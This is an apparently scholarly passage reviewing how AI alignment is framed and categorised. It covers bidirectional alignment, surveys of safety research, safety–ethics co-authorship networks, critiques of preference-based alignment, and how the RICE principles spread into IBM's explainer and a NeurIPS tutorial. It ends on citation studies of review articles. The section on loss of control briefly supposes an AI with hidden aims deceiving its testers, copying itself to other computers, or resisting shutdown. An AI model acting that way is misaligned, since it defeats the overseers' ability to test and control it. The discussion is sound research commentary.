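Hua Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, divide alignment into two directions. (This Shen is not the first author of the 2023 survey built on outer and inner alignment.) "Aligning AI to humans" covers the work that other surveys call alignment. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people to understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it. Each direction has two questions:

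| Direction | Question | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI to people | Which values matter, and how do people express them? | Ratings, conversations, options that people discard |
| AI to people | How can developers build these values in? | Training on one community's data, testing with users |
| People to AI | How do people learn to understand and question AI? | Courses, explanations, audits |
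| People to AI | How do people and societies change in response? | Working with AI, effects on jobs, regulation |

The over-trusting patients belong in the third row, and the technical schemes have no obvious place for them. The name of the second direction is awkward because it can sound like a demand that people conform to machines. *Position*, the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, refers to aligning humans "with" AI instead of "to" it. The second direction also puts regulation among people's reactions to AI. If a regulator forbids the chatbot to recommend doses, the rule constrains the company and its system, but the scheme counts it as a change in human behaviour.

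The researchers followed the PRISMA guidelines and began with 34,213 records. A keyword screen of titles and abstracts left 2,136. They kept 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers had adapted AI to different groups' values. In the last round of coding, two people classified each paper independently, with an agreement of 0.78.

Even so, nobody could repeat the selection from the published rules. According to the appendix, a paper passed the screen if it contained at least one keyword, and the keywords include "model" and "algorithm". Most machine learning abstracts contain one of these words, yet only 6% of the records passed, so the real screen must have been stricter.

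Hua Shen and colleagues excluded language-processing papers on adversarial attacks and defences, and they studied models' outputs rather than their internal representations. These choices left robustness and much of interpretability, two of the four RICE principles, largely outside the review from the start.

Its most useful result is a list of 69 human values, based mainly on the work of Shalom Schwartz, whom Ji and colleagues also cite. The researchers marked 26 values that none of the papers they reviewed had examined. Twelve of these belong to a group of 17 called "conservation", which includes respect for tradition, family security and honouring elders. Alignment researchers had paid far more attention to values such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. A scheme with a single heading for ethics would not show this imbalance.

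The marks are only a rough guide. The review marks "health" as unexamined, although it cites a study on mental health elsewhere. It also marks "obedience" as unexamined, although much alignment research tries to make systems follow instructions. The list mixes values that people hold with qualities that people want in a tool, such as accuracy.

The review also shows how terms change meaning between fields. Hua Shen and colleagues describe training a system to follow instructions and preferences as progress on inner alignment, while the 2023 survey puts the same work under outer alignment.

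Hua Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their team and the papers they reviewed came mainly from computing, and that psychology and the social study of science also bear on alignment. Their account of how societies respond to AI therefore comes mostly from computer scientists. They also found that most studies of people working with AI treated the AI as a less capable assistant, and they thought this might change.

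They have since promoted the framework as a corrective to existing alignment research, which Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) call "AI-centered, static, and unidirectional" in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Hua Shen started a workshop, a tutorial and other conference events on the subject in 2025, according to *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025).

### Whose work counts as safety

Hua Shen and colleagues widened the subject, and in *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to count more people as working on it. They object to treating AI safety as mainly the prevention of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They think this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of such threats to oppose safety measures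 in general.

The review searched for published safety research on November 1, 2023, in Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term related to a stage in a system's life. The search returned 2,666 papers. The review added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. It then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

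They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, given here from the most common to the least:

1. Noise and outliers in data
2. Lack of monitoring, including opaque models and breaches of privacy
3. Misspecified systems
4. Lack of control, including goals that conflict with people's preferences
5. Unsafe exploration
6. Adversarial attacks
7. Conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour, including resistance to correction and a few papers on existential risk

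Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this work to older safety engineering. They liken making a classifier withstand bad data to making an aircraft part reliable, and testing agents in simulation to using flight simulators.

The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research does not depend on predictions about superintelligence, but weaker evidence about how much of the field that research makes up. The search term "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data. The review also searched mainly peer-reviewed work, so it was bound to miss much of the research on existential risk, which often appears in preprints and on forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they covered few preprints and no discussions on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

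Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also don't test whether the existential framing drives researchers away. A count of papers can show that other work exists, but showing that the framing had excluded anyone would require evidence about hiring, funding, peer review or people's own decisions. They call for continued research on existential risk rather than dismissing it.

Despite its title, the review also has a technical scheme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh based their eight types on a categorization by DeepMind, and none of the types is about fairness, accountability or law, though ethical violations and privacy appear under monitoring. An engineer who studies sensor noise and has no interest in superintelligence would fit into the scheme, but a sociologist who studies how hospitals buy AI would have trouble fitting in.

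### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. They describe safety researchers as mostly concerned with control, robustness and catastrophic risk, and ethics researchers as mostly concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms.

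One review started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics.

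The main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same community. Roytburg and Miller limited this analysis to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors and 83.1% overall.

It may seem impossible for the overall figure to be higher than both of the others. But each link between the communities counts against both groups' figures and only once against the overall figure. For every such link, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links between safety authors and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 between ethics authors, which gives

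(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the published figure exactly, and the same sum also matches the figures for the networks that remain after Roytburg and Miller remove the best-connected authors. The sum allows for only two groups, but 51% of the 4,564 authors had mixed scores. Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned these people to one side or left out their links. If the links were left out, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors and excludes those most likely to connect the two communities.

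The separation is probably still real. Pairing the 2,236 unmixed authors at random would put about 51% of links within a community, far below 83.1%. But some of the other results are less striking beside their own baselines. To get one baseline, Roytburg and Miller kept the network of co-authors as it was and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among them:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
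|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the communities that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude from the first two rows that contact between the communities depends on a few people. Most of this dependence remains when the labels are random, so it arises mainly because a few authors have very many co-authors. The third row is better evidence of a divide between the communities.

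Co-authorship also cannot show whether safety researchers read or cite ethics research. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and explain that they avoided citations because these are a noisy sign of influence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) mistakenly describes their study as an analysis of citation patterns.

Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys and other introductory texts. For safety, they chose surveys that discuss the five problems of Amodei and colleagues, so they measured the field with a classification made for another purpose. The keywords could also misclassify researchers, since someone who worked on both subjects but used only one community's vocabulary would appear to belong to that community alone.

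### The case against preferences

Roytburg and Miller's communities differ partly over what an aligned system should be aligned with. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most alignment research aims at people's preferences, and that these are a poor target. They find this aim in RLHF and DPO, and in discussions of goal misgeneralization, which researchers usually describe as a mismatch between the utility function people intended and the one the system learned.

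A utility function U gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. To learn it from choices that may include mistakes, researchers often assume that the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model used in DPO.

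Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some values may not fit on one scale. A patient may be unable to rank a treatment that prolongs life against one that leaves the mind clearer. Giving each treatment a single number forces a ranking or an exact tie. If the treatments were tied, making either one slightly cheaper should decide the choice, but often it would not.

Preferences also change, and they depend on other people and on circumstances. A patient who has adapted to poor care may stop wanting anything better. A system that serves the patient's current preferences would then preserve the effects of the poor care. It might even be easier for the system to change what the patient wants than to provide it.

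With more than one person, the usual theoretical argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that the AI and every person follow the axioms of expected utility theory, that they share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone else does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

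The theorem is valid, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack its assumptions, especially that each person has a utility function and that one person's utility can be compared with another's. They also point out that the answers developers collect may not measure the utility the theorem is about. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show they think it is acceptable, and a fair procedure might give the copyright holders a veto.

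Their alternative is to align each system with standards that the people affected would negotiate for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's choices without helping to harm others. By this standard, the medicine chatbot should mention a dangerous drug interaction even if the patient would rather not hear about it.

This would change current practice less than it seems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is already a judgement about how an assistant should behave. In their view, ratings remain useful as evidence about such standards, and a single reward is acceptable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip. Who sets the standards and how they justify them would have to change.

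One objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that separate systems can serve different groups when their use harms nobody else, and that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest using the agreement people would hypothetically reach. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because whoever decides what people would have agreed to gains much of the power that negotiation was supposed to share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the paper as a research agenda, not a decisive case for any one claim.

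### Thick, collective and decolonial alignment

Other critics propose "thick" alignment, which draws on a distinction between thin and thick description. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) defines thin descriptions as numerical representations that standardize human activity and remove its cultural context, while thick descriptions use words and leave room for variety. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 for a chatbot's reply to a grieving patient is a thin description, and an account of why the reply would comfort one family and offend another is a thick one.

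The online essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* criticizes honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, the goals that Shen, Jin and colleagues borrowed from Anthropic, as "thin" moral concepts. The criticism is fair if developers treat these goals as universal formulas. But the essay draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, and in his terms honesty would normally be a thick concept because it describes conduct as well as praising it. Developers could keep the word "honesty" and still pay attention to what it requires in a particular setting.

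Alondra Nelson, who helped develop the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, uses "thick alignment" more broadly. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* summarises an interview in which Nelson connects it with public engagement, trust and cooperation between disciplines.

Collective alignment concerns who chooses the values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention collective constitutional AI, in which members of the public help write the principles used to train a chatbot. Proponents of decolonial alignment object to a few companies imposing one moral outlook on everybody. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński quote one version, by Kush Varshney, in which application developers can tune a model to the norms and values of their users.

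These proposals can conflict. A public assembly might approve principles that a minority community rejects, and a model tuned to that community might reproduce its prejudices against some of its own members. Calling all these proposals "sociotechnical" would hide a disagreement about whether a larger public may overrule a smaller one.

### The reply from researchers worried about loss of control

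A wider definition of alignment has drawbacks for people who think that advanced AI might escape human control. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three meanings of alignment: reliable task performance, social benefit and avoiding an AI takeover. They argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements would help patients who use it. But someone worried about takeover might object if the same work improved the model's grasp of its own situation, because a system with hidden aims could use that knowledge to deceive its testers.

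Jha, Svarc and Bagiński also warn that officials who use "alignment" for all of these meanings may get the wrong test. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing the meanings. An official who asked for an "alignment audit" might receive a test for demographic bias when the main worry was whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Someone concerned about loss of control would then see a completed audit that had not examined it. They point out that the opposite mistake is equally possible.

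Ethics researchers have a similar fear. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms people already suffer. Each group thinks a shared label could hide the problem it considers urgent.

The technical aims of safety and ethics research plausibly conflict, but nobody has shown by how much. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński leave it to future experiments to test how reducing a model's false statements affects its capacity for deception. They accept that some work, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, could serve several aims at once, but they consider Roytburg and Miller's proposal to unify the two fields premature.

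Their argument supports more precise labels, but it doesn't give any group sole claim to the word "alignment". They note that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on highly advanced AI. This explains why some researchers feel that others have taken it over, but a term's first use doesn't settle what it should mean now. Narrow agendas can also state their limits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that it neglects many social issues, and suggests that present-day problems in safety and ethics could be a basis for collaboration.

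### What fits under "ethicality"

RICE has one heading, ethicality, for most of this work. Fairness fits there easily, and in principle so do the values that Hua Shen and colleagues list as missing. Standards that vary by role or community fit less well, because Ji and colleagues define ethicality by norms that everyone acknowledges.

The question of who decides a system's rules does not fit the scheme at all. Two identical medicine chatbots could follow the same rules about when to withhold upsetting information, even if a company's staff wrote the rules for the first and patients, doctors and pharmacists negotiated them for the second. The two would be equally ethical by any test of their behaviour, so ethicality cannot distinguish them. Supporters of collective alignment would consider the difference important, because only the second chatbot's patients had a say in the rules and may be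 able to demand changes.

In the later version of their survey, Ji and colleagues do discuss whose values should count, but in the governance chapter rather than under ethicality. The over-trusting patients are hard to place even in the full scheme, because the alignment cycle covers a system's training, testing and regulation, and the patients' problem is what they have come to believe about the system.

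Hua Shen and colleagues' scheme compresses the other side's work in much the same way. They list existential risk as one of five challenges, and they discuss letting people halt or redirect an advanced system mostly in their proposals for future research. A researcher who studies whether a model would resist being shut down could reasonably complain that the review reduces a whole field to part of one heading.

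## How the four principles spread from a preprint to explainers and teaching

RICE puts most questions about values under a single heading, which matters more if other writers adopt the heading without the discussion. RICE is fairly easy to trace from one text to the next, because Ji and colleagues cite earlier work for each of the four principles but none for grouping them together. A later list with the same four items almost certainly comes from their survey, directly or indirectly.

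### A survey that kept changing

Ji and colleagues posted the first version of "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" as a preprint on 30 October 2023. Seventeen of the 25 authors gave Peking University as their affiliation. Two were at Cambridge, two at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, one at Carnegie Mellon and one at the University of Southern California, and two called themselves independent. The group promised to keep updating the text and had reached a sixth version by April 2025. In November 2025, ACM Computing Surveys published a shorter version online as "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey".

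In the first version of the survey, the section on the four principles (RICE) comes before the one on forward and backward alignment. The May 2024 version puts the alignment cycle first, under the heading "A Framework of Alignment", and gives the full account of RICE after it.

The 2024 version also changed the definition of ethicality from upholding "universally acknowledged norms and values", as in 2023, to upholding "human norms and values". But the figure that summarizes the four principles still referred to "global moral standards", so anyone who relied on the figure got the stronger claim that was no longer in the text.

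In July 2024 four of the authors published a Chinese-language account of the field. *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) runs to 21 pages in the proceedings of a national conference on computational linguistics in Taiyuan. Its title mentions neither RICE nor governance, though the paper may still cover both. Together with the website of tutorials and reading lists, it gave Chinese and English readers several introductions to the same group's view of the field.

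The survey also gave academics a way to cite ideas that had first appeared on forums. Of the first 430 entries in the May 2024 version's alphabetical reference list, 19 (4%) are posts on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, including sources for inner alignment, deceptive alignment and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. A later author who cites only the survey for one of these ideas does not credit the forum post.

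Some of the borrowing went from teaching to the survey. The same reference list includes a 2023 alignment course by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. So a heading that appears in both a course and the survey did not necessarily start in the survey.

### From "we identify" to "researchers have identified"

In the abstract of the first version of their survey, Ji and colleagues "identify" four principles as the key objectives of alignment. In the section on RICE, they "characterize" the objectives with these principles, and in the 2024 conclusion they "specify" the objectives and refer to "proposing" the principles. "Identify" suggests that the principles were found, while the other verbs leave more room for a choice. The most confident wording was therefore Ji and colleagues' own, and it appeared in the abstract, which most people read first.

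Two academic papers from 2024 name Ji and colleagues but alter their claim. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* says they proposed that alignment "requires" work on four key objectives. The paper keeps the more cautious verb, "proposed", but a requirement is a stronger claim than a characterization.

The paper then uses the list to argue for strong alignment, which involves understanding, as distinct from weak alignment, which it compares to quick, unreflective human reactions. It argues that a single capability would serve three of the principles, and that weak and strong alignment together could improve the fourth, robustness. Addressing all four principles makes the case for strong alignment look more complete than it is, because nobody had shown that they cover everything an aligned system needs.

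*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* turned the four principles into a classification of research problems. It also notes that the meaning of alignment varies, but that researchers often share more specific terms, such as robustness and interpretability. This is true of those two terms, but RICE contributed little to it because machine learning researchers were using both long before 2023. Ji and colleagues' definition of robustness had also required the system's objective to stay correct. The paper omits this requirement and defines robustness as how well a model handles different distributions of data, which is the term's ordinary meaning in machine learning.

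*What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), an explainer on IBM's website, states that "Researchers have identified four key principals [sic] of AI alignment" and then lists RICE. A footnote gives the survey's title, but the page doesn't name any of the survey's authors. The explainer changes "we identify" in the survey's abstract to "researchers have identified", which makes one group's claim sound like a result that the field accepts.

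Jonker and Gomstyn do name some of their other sources. They credit Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for comparing alignment to the myth of King Midas, Brian Christian for a question about learning values from past behaviour, and Nick Bostrom for a thought experiment about paperclips. But they name no one as the source of RICE, the only classification of the field's goals on the page.

### What IBM's readers get

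A staff editor and a staff writer at IBM wrote the page, which advertises IBM's AI governance products. It is useful here as evidence of how a scheme spreads, but it has little authority on what alignment is.

Their definitions resemble the survey's summary figure more closely than its main text:

| Principle | Survey's figure | Jonker and Gomstyn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | "Resilient to unforeseen disruptions" | "Resilient in unforeseen circumstances" | The system's objective should also stay correct (stated in the survey's main text) |
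| Interpretability | Decisions and intentions are comprehensible; reasoning is "unconcealed and truthful" | People can understand and explain how a model makes decisions | Honesty |
| Controllability | "Allows human intervention when needed" | Systems "respond to human intervention" | Supervising work that people cannot easily judge (main text) |
| Ethicality | "Global moral standards" and the values of human society | "Societal values and moral standards" | The word "global" |

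The first omission matters most. A CoinRun agent might run skilfully through unfamiliar levels but ignore the coin. Because it operates reliably in varying environments, it might count as robust under IBM's definition, though it would fail the survey's.

If the writers did work from the figure, they had one of the main caveats in front of them, in the caption: the principles are "not end goals in themselves" and only serve alignment. IBM's page omits this caveat, along with the survey's statement that alignment has no universally accepted definition and its admission that the broad characterization behind RICE was an explicit choice. The page covers King Midas, paperclips and a boat-racing game, so lack of space is an unconvincing explanation for these omissions.

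Ji and colleagues had also warned that frameworks in this field can become outdated within a few years. When IBM revised its page in February 2026, the sixth version had been available for ten months and the journal version for about three, but the page's footnote still gives the date of the May 2024 preprint.

The explainer is more careful than the figure in one respect. Jonker and Gomstyn write that there is no universal moral code, that values differ between cultures and even within families, and that someone has to decide which values take precedence. They do not cite the survey for this point, and it comes much later on the page than the definition of ethicality, so a reader who copies only the four bullet points will miss it.

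### Why the alignment cycle stayed behind

Jonker and Gomstyn do not mention the alignment cycle, although the version they cite presents it before RICE. Their page still covers most of the cycle's content. They list RLHF and training on synthetic data, which belong to learning from feedback, among the ways to achieve alignment. They also list red teaming, which belongs to assurance, as well as AI governance and corporate ethics boards. They describe the loop when they explain that developers can realign a model after red teaming exposes its weaknesses. Only learning under distribution shift has no counterpart on the page, and goal misgeneralization is missing from their list of risks.

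The survey gives distribution shift a whole chapter, so it can't explain that gap. IBM's page shows two of the three signs that a framing has spread: it repeats the headings, and it drops the names and caveats. It doesn't show the third, because its gaps don't match the survey's. The page is good evidence that people now repeat RICE without crediting its authors. It is poor evidence that the survey shaped how the page's writers see the wider field, since after the bullet points they don't use the four principles to organize either the risks or the methods.

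The page omits the cycle, and with it the step that makes the principles usable. In the 2024 version, training begins from "alignment requirements". These state which forms of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality developers want, in which settings, and how to measure them. For the medicine chatbot, the controllability requirement might be that it stops recommending a drug as soon as a pharmacist withdraws it. The developers would test this before every release and revise the requirement if the test or later use showed that it was inadequate. If this step is left out, a company can call its chatbot controllable without ever saying what would count as a failure.

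RICE may have spread more widely than the cycle because four nouns fit into a bulleted list, while a cycle needs a diagram or a paragraph. The survey's abstract may also have made the cycle seem less new than it was. It describes learning from feedback as "a.k.a., outer alignment" and the work on distribution shift as "a.k.a., inner alignment", so readers who knew the older terms had no reason to learn new ones. In the main text, Ji and colleagues write only that these pairs correspond approximately. These explanations are guesses, since neither IBM's writers nor anyone else has explained the choice.

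IBM's page also combines RICE with other ideas of alignment. Jonker and Gomstyn write that alignment often occurs as a phase of fine-tuning, the meaning engineers adopted after the InstructGPT paper. They then describe an "alignment problem" that grows as systems become more powerful, with superintelligence as the main worry. A newcomer could conclude that alignment is a set of four properties, a stage of production and an unsolved problem about future machines. Jonker and Gomstyn don't explain that these descriptions come from different groups of people.

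### A tutorial that quotes the survey and teaches something else

In December 2025, just over two years after the survey came out, its definition of alignment appeared on a slide about "traditional" alignment research at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The slide comes from *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025). Its first speaker, Hua Shen, developed the two-way framework described in the previous section.

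The slide gives three definitions, from IBM's explainer, Wikipedia and the survey. IBM's definition, about "encoding human values and goals into AI models", is worded differently from the survey's and may be independent of it. But a student who read both IBM's explainer and the survey would find the same four principles in each, and could easily mistake this for independent agreement when one had taken them from the other.

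The tutorial itself does not follow RICE. Its main parts, with the time planned for each, were:

- People's role in AI development, and the alignment of values (25 minutes)
- Pluralistic and collective alignment (35 minutes)
- Evaluation and oversight (35 minutes)
- A safety argument for "Scientist AI", presented by Yoshua Bengio (20 minutes)

Shen's part divides people by role. People design AI systems, oversee them and work alongside them, and can also be persuaded or manipulated by them. RICE describes only the properties of a system, so it can't show that the same person may both oversee a chatbot and be a target of its manipulation.

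Mitchell Gordon's part shows how much a course can make of a subject that RICE leaves inside one heading. Gordon objects that most alignment work assumes a single set of values, and presents "jury learning" as one response. Suppose a website wants to know whether a comment is toxic. The usual method asks several people and takes the majority answer, so whoever happened to label the data decides. In jury learning, the website's staff first choose the make-up of a jury, for example how many of its members should be parents or hold particular political views. The system then

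1. picks matching people from those who labelled the original data,
2. predicts how each of them would rate the comment,
3. averages the ratings, and
4. repeats this with other matching people and takes the median result.

In Gordon's example, three such juries gave a comment 0.99, 1.14 and 0.93 on a scale that runs to 4, so the verdict was the median, 0.99, or slightly toxic. When participants in a study chose their own juries, the results differed from those of a standard classifier for 14% of comments, most often on divisive subjects such as racism. The method makes the choice of jurors visible but doesn't settle who they should be. The company behind the medicine chatbot could use it to see whether an answer that satisfies most raters would also satisfy pharmacists.

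The word "traditional" is unfair to the 2024 version of the survey. In it, Ji and colleagues make nearly the same objection as Gordon, that methods such as RLHF often treat feedback as if it came from one "monolithic human source". They also call for research on settings with many people and many AI systems, and on predicting AI's effects on society. Shen and colleagues made the survey look narrower by taking a short extract without these passages, just as IBM's writers made RICE look more settled by taking one without the caveats.

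The tutorial is also evidence against the idea that RICE has become the standard way to teach alignment. Its speakers clearly knew the survey but built their teaching on a different framework, and Shen's slides link to a university course on human-AI alignment. However, Shen had helped create that framework, and people tend to teach their own. One tutorial also cannot show what most courses do.

### What a citation would count

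A citation count would not reflect how these uses matter. The paper on strong and weak alignment uses RICE as a list of aims, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* uses it as a classification of research, and each adds one citation. The tutorial takes a definition and leaves out the four principles, but it would also add one if its speakers wrote it up as a paper with the same reference. IBM's page presents all four principles as the field's own, but it would normally add none, because academic indexes mostly exclude company websites.

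A high citation count would therefore show that many authors found the survey worth citing, but not that they used its headings to organize their own thinking. They might have cited it for a definition, as a general reference in a first paragraph, or for its account of one of the hundreds of methods it covers. The count is also hard to establish because the preprint, the journal version and the Chinese paper have different titles, and an index may list them separately or merge them.

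Searching for the four nouns together would be a better test of whether RICE has spread, provided that someone then checked how each text credits them. Copying errors can help identify a text's source, as they do when historians work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. IBM misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the error was still there after the revision of February 2026, so a text that lists the four key "principals" of alignment probably took them from IBM rather than the survey.

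## What measured studies show about review articles and research fields

Citations across millions of papers can show whether attention shifts after a review appears, though they reveal little about how people use any one survey. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, looked for such shifts in 5.9 million journal articles published between 1990 and 2016. Most articles cited in authoritative reviews later received fewer citations than expected, while a few that connected different specialisms became more central.

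### Which reviews and papers they counted

McMahan and McFarland started from Annual Reviews, a publisher whose journals invite experts to summarise research areas. For each of 52 Annual Reviews journals, they found the 50 journals it cited most and collected every article that Web of Science held from them. This gave them 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals in the natural and social sciences, engineering, medicine and the humanities, but no books or conference papers. Annual Reviews articles had cited about 509,000 of the 5.9 million, or 9%.

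In their study, McMahan and McFarland counted only articles in Annual Reviews journals as reviews. They considered the database's own label for reviews unreliable, and they wanted articles that readers would recognise as authoritative. This leaves many other reviews in the comparison group, which should make any effect look smaller than it is.

### How much attention cited papers lose

Simply comparing a paper's citations before and after a review would be misleading. Citations tend to peak about five years after publication and then fall anyway, and reviewers choose papers that are already attracting attention. McMahan and McFarland therefore estimated how many citations each paper would have received without the review. In simplified form, their model is

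log λ = a + bt + ct² + d log₂(1 + R) + eQ

Here λ is the expected number of citations a paper receives from ordinary articles t years after publication. a, b and c describe the natural rise and fall in its citations, and R is the number of Annual Reviews articles that have cited it, lagged by one year. Q, or "reviewability", measures how often reviewers could have cited the paper but didn't. It is based on how often other writers cited the paper alongside works that reviewers chose to cite. The full model also adjusts for the journal, the subject and the paper's length.

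The estimate for d is −0.119. A first review raises log₂(1 + R) from 0 to 1, so it multiplies expected citations in each later year by e^(−0.119), or 0.89, a loss of 11%. This figure describes a baseline article, whereas the median loss among articles that reviews cited was 38%. About 30% of the cited articles gained citations, and roughly an eighth of those more than doubled their total.

McMahan and McFarland think that later writers often cite a review instead of the papers it summarises. For example, someone who mentions the weaknesses of RLHF in passing may cite one survey instead of the five papers that reported them.

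An earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no significant change in citations to biomedical papers from 1990 after reviews first cited them in 1992 or 1995. A smaller comparison in clinical research gave no meaningful support for a loss either. The study is hard to compare with McMahan and McFarland's because it examined one year's papers in one area and did not restrict itself to Annual Reviews. McMahan and McFarland also estimate a smaller loss in medical and health journals than in most others, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone applies both methods to the same papers, 38% is best read as a figure for one prestigious kind of review.

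### From clusters to hubs

McMahan and McFarland also asked whether reviews change how the papers in a literature are connected. They used co-citation, which occurs when a later paper cites two works together. If many writers cite the same two papers together, those writers probably see the papers as related.

Suppose a small field has seven papers. Three are about reward models (R1, R2 and R3), three are about interpretability (I1, I2 and I3), and the seventh, X, uses interpretability tools to find errors in a reward model. At first, writers cite the three reward papers together and the three interpretability papers together, but they cite X only with R1 and I1. A review then presents X as the work that connects the two subjects. Afterwards, writers cite X with all six other papers, and the only other pairs they still cite together are R1 with R2 and I1 with I2.

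| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs cited together | 8 | 8 |
| Average number of steps between two papers | 2.19 | 1.62 |
| Chance that two papers linked to a third are linked to each other | 55% | 32% |

The field has become more compact, because a reader can get from any paper to any other through X. It has also become less clustered, because the links from R3 now lead to X rather than directly to the other reward papers.

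In the real data, McMahan and McFarland mapped the co-citations among the works each article cited, for seven years before and seven years after the article appeared. They computed weighted versions of the two measures in the table, relative to random networks with similar numbers of links. They then paired about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles published elsewhere that covered similar-looking areas, many of which were themselves reviews. After an Annual Reviews article, the average path was 0.11 standard deviations shorter than in the matched area, and clustering was 0.07 standard deviations lower.

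These changes are far smaller than those in the invented field. When McMahan and McFarland compared Annual Reviews with articles of all kinds, the difference in clustering was 0.21 standard deviations. About two thirds of that difference disappeared in the matched comparison, which suggests that young research areas tend to lose their separate clusters with or without an Annual Reviews article.

The papers that gained the most centrality were already fairly central and lay between clusters. For a paper in the top 5% for both centrality and bridging, the expected rise in centrality was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

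One of McMahan and McFarland's three worked examples is a 1997 review of climate research by Edward Parson and Karen Fisher-Vanden, which connected models of the atmosphere with models of economic and political change. Over the next seven years, writers cited the two kinds of work together more often, but papers on climate modelling, which had been a tight group, were cited together less often. McMahan and McFarland chose the examples as illustrations and say that three cases cannot validate the mechanism.

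### Recognition at the price of hidden disputes

McMahan and McFarland call this process "creative destruction". In their view, outsiders accept a new area as a legitimate field only after someone has simplified it. A review does this by telling a story about the area built around a few works, which hides much of the specialised discussion and conflict. By this account, a successful alignment survey would help a machine learning researcher see that the field exists, but make it harder to see that people in the field disagree about how to divide it.

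The data support the first half of this interpretation better than the second. They show which works people cited and which they cited together, but not whether those works agree. A dispute could even become more visible if the works at the centre of the network took opposite sides. To find out whether reviews hide disputes, someone would have to read a sample of later papers and record which disagreements they mention.

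It is also uncertain how much of the change reviews cause. Matching can account for the measured features of a research area, but an editor may invite a review because experts already see that separate groups are starting to work together. As a check, McMahan and McFarland removed every later paper that cited the review, and the results barely changed. They take this as a sign that reviews influence even people who don't cite them, but the same result would be expected if the area had been changing for other reasons.

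In a later blog post, McMahan adds that another reviewer might have put different works at the centre, and that reviews could reinforce barriers based on gender or race. Reviews are cited more than other articles on average, but Matt Clancy, in *Literature Reviews and Innovation*, describes the evidence on their actual influence as scant.

### Large fields and a stable canon

Attention can also concentrate on a few works even without reviews. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected a field's most-cited papers, its canon, to change less as the field grew, for two reasons. Readers with too much to read interpret new work by relating it to papers they already know. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, so none spreads through the whole field.

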